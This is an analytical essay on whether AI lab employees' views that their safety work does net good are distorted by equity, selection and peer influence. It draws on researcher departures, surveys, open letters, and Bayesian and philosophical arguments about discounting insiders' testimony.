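Anthropic's own founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). One of them, Ben Mann, had helped design OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The notes to his interview, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI*, describe the founders as leaving with the entire safety team. Another founder, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had not objected to selling AI models in principle. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he could leave and pursue his own.

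The founders had lost confidence in how OpenAI would build frontier models, but they evidently did not think building them was harmful in itself, since they left to build more. OpenAI lost these critics, but they stayed in the industry as supporters of frontier AI.

When a researcher moves from one lab to another, the average level of concern can fall at both labs even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose four people at OpenAI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 4%, 6% and 20%, and three people at Anthropic put it at 25%, 30% and 35%. The averages are 8% and 30%. If the person who says 20% moves to Anthropic, the averages fall to 4% and 27.5%.

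OpenAI later rebuilt its safety staff. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both men resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the company had put new products ahead of safety, and he joined Anthropic the same month. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

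The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in spring 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. That August he told *Fortune* that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up individually, without coordinating. If the usual turnover for that period had been 10%, the group would have lost about three people instead of about 14. But the count comes from a critic and includes everyone who left, whatever their reason. John Schulman, for instance, moved to Anthropic that month to concentrate on alignment, and said that OpenAI had supported such research well.

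Most of those who explained why they left criticised their employer or wanted to work elsewhere, and did not call their own research harmful. *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a former member of the Superalignment team who accused OpenAI of putting "newer, shinier products" ahead of safety. The staff who remained at OpenAI probably had a better opinion of the company, on average, than the staff before the departures. The departures are weak evidence of whether people who think safety research itself does harm are leaving the field.

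### Sharma and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and hoped to study poetry. He had worked there since 2023, led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. According to Landymore, Sharma wrote in his farewell letter that employees faced constant pressure to "set aside what matters most", but gave almost no details. He also warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one.

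Sharma did not call his own research harmful or accuse Anthropic of any specific reckless act. He may have thought that its staff, himself included, were failing to live up to their values, or he may just have wanted a different life. Anyone sorting departing researchers into supporters and doubters would have to guess where to put him.

Jacob Coxon was much clearer when he resigned from Anthropic that September. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model gains much of its ability by learning from vast amounts of data. He wrote in a series of posts that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

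He judged both his employers and the race they were in to be reckless. He did not say outright that his own research had done harm, but it is hard not to infer this, because he had helped make models more capable and now thought a temporary ban on such work might be needed to prevent a global race. He urged other lab researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

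Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. He left after only four months, without Anthropic shares. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which a ban on improving models would probably make less valuable.

Coxon's case shows how quickly a lab can lose a doubter. A lab that surveyed its staff once a year could hire someone like him in May, lose him in September and never record his opinion. But unlike Rotblat, Coxon could say why he was leaving. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, by Huamani's account, and two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of them. Such a public departure removes one doubter but could make the remaining staff more doubtful.

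Coxon's resignation was also unusual. Nolan observes that earlier resignations of this kind had mostly been aimed at OpenAI, and Fortune counts it as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. Even 50 such departures would hardly have changed the average opinion of several thousand people. Only the quieter departures could do that. Landymore gives the example of the economist Tom Cunningham, who told colleagues in an internal message before leaving OpenAI that the company was turning his research team into a propaganda arm and discouraging the publication of unfavourable results.

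### Other reasons to leave or stay

No public dataset links lab employees' opinions of their work to whether they later left, so the 5% and 25% rates in the example are assumptions. The real gap could be smaller for several reasons.

People leave jobs because of bad managers, better offers, illness, children or boredom. If these reasons account for most departures and affect supporters and doubters equally, they reduce the staff without changing its mix of views. Supporters may even leave faster than doubters in some years. An AI enthusiast is well placed to start a company, and someone who values safety research may prefer to do it at a university.

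Some doubters also stay because they hope to have influence. They can believe that the company does harm but that their own presence there does good, which Carlsmith treats as separate questions. He was not confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it plausible enough to join and find out. Someone who joins with that uncertainty may well stay for years with mixed feelings, and would be hard to count as either a supporter or a doubter.

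Equity can delay departures so that many happen at once. An employee who doubts the work but is waiting for shares to vest, or for permission to sell them, looks contented until the date arrives. If many people at Anthropic resign soon after staff are next allowed to sell shares, some of them may have come to doubt the work long before.

Safety teams can also lose people who decide that AI is not very dangerous. They may move to capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, because they see little left for safety research to prevent. Suppose a team has 50 people who think the danger is great and their work reduces it, 25 who think the danger is great but their work makes it worse, and 25 who think the danger is small and the work is pointless. If 5% of those who believe in the work and 25% of everyone else leave each year, after three years the share who believe in the work rises from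 50% to 67%, and the share who think the danger is great rises from 75% to 84%. Departures can thus make a team both more worried about AI and more convinced that its work helps.

### Following people out

People who leave a job often give safe answers in exit interviews. They may need a reference, want to stay friends with colleagues or have signed an agreement that limits what they can say. In *A Study of Exit Interviews* (1985), Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso compared the reasons people gave on leaving a company with what they said 18 months later. The share who blamed their supervisors rose from 4% to 24%, while the share who cited pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%. An outside researcher who contacted former lab staff a year or two after they left would probably get franker answers than the lab did.

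The later answers are also open to bias. A person who gave up valuable shares may remember their moral objection as firmer than it was, and one who moved to a rival has a reason to defend their new employer.

An independent body could build a better record by asking new staff, in confidence, whether they think the lab's work does good or harm, repeating the question every few months, and noting who later leaves. People would then have given their opinions before they had a departure to explain. If 5% of supporters and 25% of doubters left each year, the difference would probably be detectable within a year, even at a lab of 100 people. Detecting a difference between 12% and 15% would take thousands of people, but Anthropic probably has enough staff.

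With those records, the researchers could also correct for the departures. In the original example, each doubter still at the lab after three years represents about 2.4 of the original doubters, and each remaining supporter about 1.2 of the original supporters. Weighting their answers by these numbers would bring the supporters' share down from 75% to 60%. The records would also show how many people had changed their minds while at the lab, which no survey of current staff or former staff alone can reveal. Staff would have to trust the body never to pass their answers to the lab, and doubters, who have the most to lose from a leak, would be the most likely to refuse to take part.

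## What practitioners say in surveys and in public

No such record is public yet, so the evidence about practitioners' opinions comes from surveys and their public statements. If pay and loyalty distort judgment, a lab's staff should think better of its work than equally well-informed outsiders do, and the gap should widen with equity and seniority. Selection would also produce a gap, but it would exist on the day people join and wouldn't grow as their shares gain value. If insiders have learned more, the gap should be widest where they see evidence that outsiders don't, and should narrow once outsiders see it too. Comparing staff by seniority alone can't separate these explanations, because senior staff usually have more equity, have seen more evidence and have stayed while others left.

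Most of the surveys that come closest to testing these predictions measure how dangerous people think AI is. None measures whether people think their own work does more good than harm, which is a separate judgment. Carlsmith, for example, thinks the danger is great but judges Anthropic net positive, and someone else could think the danger is small but their own work slightly harmful.

### Surveys that compare employers and roles

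For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for three of them.

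| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups disagreed sharply about the danger but hardly at all about safety work. People in industry rejected the first statement most firmly, whereas safety researchers should have done so if people favoured their own work.

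This is weak evidence because the sample is so small. Ten respondents were safety researchers, but every published average for that group equals a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven had answered two points lower, their average on safety work would have matched industry's. The statement is also a poor measure of whether respondents think safety research does good or harm. Critics such as Ellen think safety research speeds up AI, so they could firmly deny that it slows progress and still think it does harm.

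Field also asked how soon people should build artificial general intelligence. Among industry respondents, 36% wanted it built as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. Most safety researchers preferred "eventually, but not soon". Financial interest could explain why industry respondents were keener. But the industry group had fewer than 20 people, and it was open to any machine learning engineer or researcher, not just frontier lab staff.

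An older survey shows a much larger difference between employers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. In the comments on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, he reported that MIRI staff gave an average of 80% and people who named another employer gave an average of 28%. For the same loss caused by too little technical safety research, the averages were 70% and 19%.

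The MIRI average is based on five people's answers. Equity can't easily explain the gap, since MIRI is a non-profit and has no shares to give. MIRI may have attracted and hired people who were already alarmed, its staff may have persuaded one another, or they may have had better arguments. The second question is a little more relevant to whether safety research does good or harm, because anyone who gives a high answer must think that enough good safety research would help. But Bensinger told respondents to imagine a huge, well-coordinated effort, so their answers don't show what they thought of the research people were actually doing.

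The largest surveys pool researchers from universities and companies. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Nolan reports that the typical answer to such a question in the 2022 survey was also 5%, but 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of advanced AI systems.

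Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a critic who thought the survey's scenarios were vague about what the AI could do and when. The article also notes that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, so the people who write the questions may have their own preferences. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern.

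*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how attendees at a Harvard event answered a similar question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers. The study attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the wording had also changed and AI had advanced in the meantime. People who work at frontier labs also chose to be there, and taking a job is a much bigger commitment than attending an event.

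The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned that AI would cause job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. About half of the experts would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed the results with Rob Wiblin in 2025.

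People who earn their living from AI were therefore more favourable to it, as we would expect if money influenced their views. But they also know more about it, and many chose the field because they expected good things from it. Nearly 80% of the experts, but only 27% of the public, thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day. The experts may have been closer to the truth, because people don't always notice when they are using AI.

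### Interviews with lab staff and safety researchers

Few surveys include many people from frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rank the dangers of AI, and only nine of them worked at a frontier company, compared with 102 at universities. Nine people are too few to show whether opinions vary with equity or seniority.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview about AI systems that could take over AI research and so improve themselves. Twenty-five agreed, including seven current and four former frontier lab researchers and nine academics, and were interviewed in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those with little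 concern were mostly academics. Most current lab staff saw a clear path to such systems, while former staff were divided.

Participants offered several explanations for the gap. One former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had repeatedly seen arguments about AI's limits turn out to be false. Lab staff also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the danger, whereas a PhD student said academics who raised it risked looking like crackpots. Some pointed out that "deep believers" leave universities to join labs, and sceptics said that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. These explanations involve learning, conformity, selection and money, but the sample was small and it isn't possible to tell from the interviews how much each contributed.

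The result contradicts the simplest prediction, that people paid by a lab will play down the danger. But a belief that AI will soon do its own research makes a lab's shares look more valuable, so money could push staff towards this fear. The comparison is also weaker because one researcher alone devised the categories for the analysis, and Claude, which is made by one of the companies involved, sorted participants' positions on the main questions.

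*Big Picture AI Safety* comes closest to asking practitioners whether their work does good or harm. It reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, whether it could backfire, and whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Some said the community had supported the leading AI companies and so fuelled the race between them, while others thought calling for a pause had been a mistake.

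Safety researchers can thus admit that their community has done harm, though naming a whole movement's mistake is easier than concluding that one's current job is a mistake. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. A few participants objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of how their work would help.

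### Insiders who agree that AI could kill everyone

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, two researchers who still worked there publicly agreed with him about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

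The other was Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing AI systems and was writing in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. In his view, they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. He thought existing methods could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. The plan, so far as there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

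This doesn't fit well with the idea that pay makes people complacent, because senior staff usually hold the most equity. If Marks is right, concern rises with financial stake. His remark is one insider's impression, without numbers, and he may hear more from safety staff than from others. But Axios had also spoken to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, and found them increasingly worried. Axios mentions critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Their theory doesn't easily explain why Hubinger would announce that his employer has no plan.

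Still, both men combined a grim view of AI with a favourable view of their own or their employer's work. Marks wrote that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, even Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under rather than fake.

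Safety research seems more valuable the more dangerous AI is, and the level of danger can determine whether the research does net good or harm. Suppose a safety team's methods remove a twentieth of whatever risk exists, but the team also speeds up development, which adds 0.4 percentage points of risk. If the existing risk is 20%, the team removes one point and adds 0.4, so it does net good. If the risk is 4%, the team removes 0.2 points and adds 0.4, so it does net harm. But if the risk it adds is proportional to the existing risk, the level of danger doesn't affect whether the team does net good or harm.

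For researchers who make models more capable, a high estimate of the danger makes their work look worse, unless they can argue that someone more careless would do it instead. Alarm from them is therefore better evidence of candour than the same alarm from Hubinger or Marks. Hubinger's and Marks's statements are evidence against the idea that salary and shares prevent lab staff from seeing or discussing the danger, but they provide almost no evidence about whether money, colleagues or past investment affects how staff judge their own contribution.

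### What signing the July letter shows

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is the largest public statement by lab staff. A copy of the signatory list from the day the letter appeared has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By September, the total had passed 1,300.

The letter's signatories said there was a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They called for an international effort to create tools for pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

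*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count of signatures from the first evening. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, based on LinkedIn's employee counts. These shares are weak evidence of how many people disagreed with the letter, since many may not have seen it by then. Anthropic's share may be higher because the company has attracted worried people, or because its chief executive and several co-founders signed.

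Signing the letter did not require much courage, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it and its wording suited people with very different opinions. One signatory at OpenAI, Leo Gao, described a deadly race that only a coordinated slowdown could stop. Another said he was not in favour of stopping and looked forward to many kinds of superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter still understated the danger. None of them had to say whether their own work was making things better or worse.

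In the letter, these signatories asked for a way to slow everyone down together, which is some evidence that lab staff mean it when they argue that less careful rivals would build AI anyway. The evidence would be stronger if the signatories had supported a particular agreement that would cost their employer money.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a 2026 letter urging limits on the military use of AI. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement with the US Department of War that Anthropic had rejected. The signatories risked annoying their employers, so the letter is some evidence that lab staff will oppose a profitable decision. But it concerned how a customer might use the models, and a researcher can object to that use and still approve of the research that produced the models.

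### Telling a motive from a prior belief

If a future survey did ask whether AI labs' work does good or harm, and lab staff judged it more favourably than outsiders did, this would not by itself show bias. Little and Nunnari point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that rational and motivated learning often look similar.

For example, suppose Ruth is 90% sure that her interpretability work does good, and Omar, who works at a university, is 50% sure that it does. Both think there is a 50% chance that a certain critic knows the facts, and that otherwise the critic's verdict is no better than a coin toss. The critic then says that Ruth's work does harm.

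Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, Ruth should become 75% sure that the work does good, and Omar 25%. Ruth should also lower her estimate of the chance that the critic knows the facts from 50% to about 17%, while Omar should leave his at 50%. To an observer, Ruth seems to be dismissing a critic whom Omar takes seriously, but she has followed the same rule as Omar, without wishful thinking affecting how she revised her estimates. Whether her original 90% was justified is a separate question, and a motive could have influenced that figure.

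Omar's case points to a better test. He thought good and harm equally likely, so neither verdict would have told him anything about the critic's reliability. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) puts every participant in this position by first asking for a median estimate, a number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. Participants then see a message saying the answer is above or below that number, and judge whether the message is true. Someone who follows Bayes' rule should trust both messages equally. If participants trust one direction more, they have a motive to believe it, and a strong prior belief can't explain the difference.

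Researchers couldn't run this test directly on whether safety research does good or harm, because nobody knows the true answer. They could run it on related facts, such as how many months passed before a rival lab used a technique that Ruth's lab had published. If Ruth's colleagues trusted the message "later than you think" more than "sooner than you think", they would probably be reluctant to believe that their work helps rivals. Outsiders could take the same test for comparison.

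In Little's model in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, people who want to reach one conclusion also distort beliefs connected to it. Someone who wants to think well of a politician may come to think that the newspapers criticising the politician are biased. In the same way, a researcher who wants to think well of their work may underestimate how competent its critics are or how much it helps competitors, so these beliefs are also worth checking for bias.

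Another test uses the order in which people receive information. Little and Nunnari note that this order should not affect the final beliefs of someone who follows Bayes' rule. It can affect them if one piece of information gives people a motive to read the next one differently. A lab could randomly choose which applicants receive its strongest critics' essays before a job offer and which receive them afterwards. Once everyone had received both, an independent researcher could ask whether they thought the lab's work did good. If those who read the essays after the offer were more favourable, the offer had probably changed how they read the essays.

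### What stays out of view

Surveys and public statements are useful only if people can say what they think. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them indefinitely from criticising the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of people who refused. When journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it. People who left before then had a financial reason to stay silent, so their silence is poor evidence that they approved of the company's work.

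The next month, former OpenAI employees said in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. They wanted more protection than existing law offered, as the headline of The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* indicates.

Companies can also require staff to get approval before publishing. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or dangerous technical details, but approval can also filter opinions. Suppose 60 employees write favourable essays about their lab's work and 40 write critical ones. If the company approves 90% of the favourable essays and 45% of the critical ones, readers will see 54 favourable and 18 critical essays. Favourable essays will then make up 75% of those published, compared with 60% of those written. A strict approval rule could also meet Carlsmith's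 condition for leaving Anthropic.

People also censor themselves. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but had expressed fear to him in private. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the July letter's first-day list (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, even though the letter's request was fairly mild. Some may have worried about their employers and others about strangers online.

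California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide a way to report such dangers anonymously. The law would help an employee who knew that a lab was about to release a model capable of helping people make biological weapons. It would do little for Ruth if she concluded that her papers help rival labs more than they help safety. She would have no specific danger to report, and these protections would not cover a public essay about her conclusion.

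## How far a practitioner's estimate should be discounted

A critic could know all about Ruth's shares, her eight years in interpretability, her friends at the lab and the interviews that screened out doubters, and still not know whether her work does harm. Rejecting a belief because of its origin, without looking at the evidence for it, is the genetic fallacy.

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the common habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining "how he became so silly" (quoted in Futility Closet, 2023). His example is a man who has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the arithmetic. The man's wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may explain the mistake. A comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017)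 quotes Lewis accusing Bulverists of claiming reasons for their own beliefs while allowing their opponents only causes.

### Arguments and testimony

Lewis's rule works well when an argument can be checked. Suppose Ruth argues that her method found nine of ten faults that colleagues had planted in a model, while a simpler method found four. An outsider can examine the test, and her shares have no bearing on whether the argument is sound. If she instead says she has watched how the lab uses her results and is convinced they do more good than harm, a listener has to take her word for it. How much weight her word deserves depends on how likely she would be to say something different if the work were harmful, and a motive makes that less likely.

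Many statements combine an argument that readers can check with a judgment they have to take partly on trust, and only the judgment calls for a discount. Readers of Carlsmith's essay can work out whether a careful lab at the frontier could in principle lower the risk, but they have to trust him to some extent when he judges that Anthropic is unusually likely to behave well.

A motive can also affect which arguments a reader sees. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, use "rationalization" for cases where something like self-interest makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases their search for justifications. Suppose ten equally strong considerations bear on Ruth's work, five on each side, and she presents the five favourable ones and one of the others. A reader could confirm that all six are correct and still get the wrong impression.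 To check her case, the reader also has to look for the four she left out.

### How much one answer should move a listener

Bayes' rule shows how far to trust an answer that nobody can check. In terms of odds, it is

odds after hearing the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a practitioner's answer is the probability of that answer if the work does good, divided by its probability if the work does harm. Suppose practitioners say "positive" 95% of the time when their work does good and 80% of the time when it does harm, and otherwise say "negative". The ratio for "positive" is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and the ratio for "negative" is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

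| Chance that the work does good, before asking | After hearing "positive" | After hearing "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 6% |
| 50% | 54% | 20% |
| 80% | 83% | 50% |

A listener who starts at even odds should hardly react to the usual answer but should take the unusual one seriously. Shading produces the same imbalance. In the earlier example with 12 judgments, suppose the true total is either one spread above zero or one spread below. If the practitioner is unbiased, hearing "positive" raises the listener's probability that the total is above zero from 50% to 84%, and hearing "negative" lowers it to 16%. If the practitioner shades every judgment by 0.3, "positive" raises it only to 65%, but "negative" lowers it to 4%, because the practitioner reached that answer despite the shading.

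The figures of 95% and 80% are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often practitioners approve of harmful work. If they approved of harmful work 95% of the time, as often as good work, a listener would learn nothing from hearing "positive". That answer would be evidence of harm only if practitioners approved of harmful work more often than good work, and none of the pressures on them gives a reason to expect that.

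A barely positive answer can be evidence of harm. Suppose that when the work does good, 70% of practitioners call it clearly positive, 25% barely positive and 5% negative, and that when it does harm, the shares are 35%, 45% and 20%. The total giving either positive answer is 95% when the work does good and 80% when it does harm. Starting from even odds, "clearly positive" raises the chance that the work does good to 67%, while "barely positive" lowers it to 36%. A careful person may say "barely positive" about everything, so a listener should allow for temperament.

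### Dissenters and people who leave

The fall from 50% to 20% assumes that the listener chose whom to ask before knowing the answer. By the same figures, 250 people at a lab of 5,000 would call the work harmful even if it did good, so a journalist looking for someone to say so would find one whether or not it was true. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, compares this problem to a trial, where a sensible juror knows that a lawyer will find an expert who supports the client, and may discount that expert's opinion without thinking the expert is biased.

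The number of people who resign from a lab in protest is much better evidence of whether its work does good than the mere fact that someone has resigned. Suppose that, on average, two people a year would publicly resign over the harm they believe the lab does if its work were good, and five would if its work were harmful. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 86% in the first case and 99% in the second. A listener who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the work does good should therefore lower that only to 47% on hearing that someone has resigned. Learning that exactly two people resigned that year should instead raise it to 76%, and learning that exactly five did should lower it to 17%.

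A single resignation like Coxon's, however striking, is weak evidence about whether the lab's work does harm, though the reasons he gives may be very informative. Resignation counts are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what rate to expect from a lab whose work does good, and because resignations aren't independent. If one departure prompts three friends to follow, the four departures are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

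People who have left also have a choice to justify, and new friends or an audience may reward them for criticising their old employer. Suppose that a year after resigning in protest, 90% of leavers would call their former work harmful if it did harm, and 60% would if it did good. Someone who thought good and harm equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that the work does good only from 50% to 40% after hearing one leaver call it harmful.

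What researchers wrote while still undecided about leaving a lab is better evidence than what they wrote after deciding to leave. Giving up a lot to resign shows that a person means what they say, but people can be sincere and wrong. Among researchers who leave, the most useful may be those who criticise the lab while still holding its shares, since they know it from the inside and would lose money if others acted on the criticism.

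### A hundred colleagues who agree

Listeners often find agreement among many insiders more convincing than one insider's opinion. If 100 colleagues each said "positive" and their answers were independent, the likelihood ratio would be 1.19 to the 100th power, or roughly 29 million to one. But colleagues read the same papers, hear the same internal news and have lunch together, so their errors are correlated.

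Suppose each colleague's estimate has a typical error of 1 and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* estimates is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 100 colleagues and a correlation of 0.5, that is 100/50.5, or about two. Asking 1,000 colleagues would still give the equivalent of about two. If two independent "positive" answers are a fair guide, a listener who starts at 50% should end at about 59%.

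In the formula, colleagues' shared error is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. If they all lean the same way, averaging their estimates doesn't remove any of the bias. In the entry model, the staff of a lab whose work has no net effect overrate it by 0.8 on average, even though everyone reasons honestly and independently. If a visitor averaged the opinions of 100 of them, the result would usually be between 0.7 and 0.9. Interviewing more of them would make the visitor more confident in the average without bringing it closer to the true value of zero.

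People whose errors have different sources are much more useful than additional colleagues. If colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of one practitioner and one equally accurate outsider with unrelated errors is slightly more accurate than the average of 100 practitioners. Even if the outsider's typical error were 1.5 times the practitioner's, including their estimate at a lower weight would help more than adding a second colleague's. A lab that wants to know whether its work does harm should therefore look for a few well-informed people elsewhere rather than poll more of its own staff.

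### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Practitioners also have to decide how to account for the pressures on their own judgment. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences, factors that affected a belief but have no bearing on whether it is true.

Naming a cause of someone's belief isn't always a criticism. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with a man who believes his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief. Similarly, "Ruth thinks interpretability does good because she works at the lab" may mean that her shares in the lab influenced her, or that she saw evidence at work that outsiders haven't.

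The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between kinds of truth that those who studied at Harvard tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

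White argues that such discoveries are worrying only because they reveal disagreement with equally intelligent people. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that a bias can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire population, their agreement would not be reassuring. Ruth's position at the lab is a milder version of this. Her colleagues may agree with her because the same shares, friendships and hiring process affected them all.

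Vavova uses an imaginary experiment to test whether a person with good evidence can count it as luck that their upbringing or job led them to the right answer, on the grounds that only the evidence matters. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for sick elderly patients and become convinced that it works. Then you learn that the video contained hidden cues that made half the participants read the data as supporting the treatment, and nobody will tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to conclude that you must have been in the lucky half because pet therapy does work. Suppose you were 80% sure, and that 80% is the right confidence if you saw no cues but 50% is right if you did. You should now be 65% sure, the average of the two.

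From cases like this, Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief, as far as they can, to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Ruth therefore can't clear herself of bias by arguing that her work does good and so her belief that it does is correct.

Vavova rejects a stricter rule that would require people to lower their confidence unless they could independently prove they were reliable. Nobody could meet this standard for all their beliefs at once, and it would apply to a lab's critics as much as to its staff. The mere possibility of bias, which everyone faces, is therefore not enough to require people to lower their confidence.

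Ruth has more reason to doubt her estimate than the mere possibility that it is biased. In experiments that assigned stakes at random, the stakes changed people's private beliefs, and Ruth's stake is much larger than the participants' were. The hiring filter gives her another independent reason for doubt. She also knows which way these pressures push, which she needs to know to correct for them. Cohen lacks this knowledge in one of Vavova's variants on his case, where a cook at one of the two universities has been lacing the food with drugs that cause false beliefs. He knows there is an even chance that he ate them, but not which of his beliefs to change or how.

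Some practitioners may have good reason to discount their estimates less. Vavova suggests that Cohen could keep his view if he learned that Harvard's leading figure was very charismatic and Oxford's was a bore, since Harvard students would then be more likely to have followed their teacher blindly. Similarly, a practitioner who reached their estimate in a university department that disliked AI labs, before applying to any, has less reason to think that a lab influenced it.

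### When to call someone biased

Ballantyne asks what a person needs to know before dismissing someone else's opinion as biased. He considers four ways of reasoning.

People who argue that they are right, so anyone equally informed who disagrees must be biased, could use the same argument to dismiss everyone who disagrees, including people who know more than they do. They could instead try to establish bias by showing that the evidence compels one answer and that their opponent has seen it. That works against someone who believes the earth is flat, but no such evidence exists on whether safety research does good or harm.

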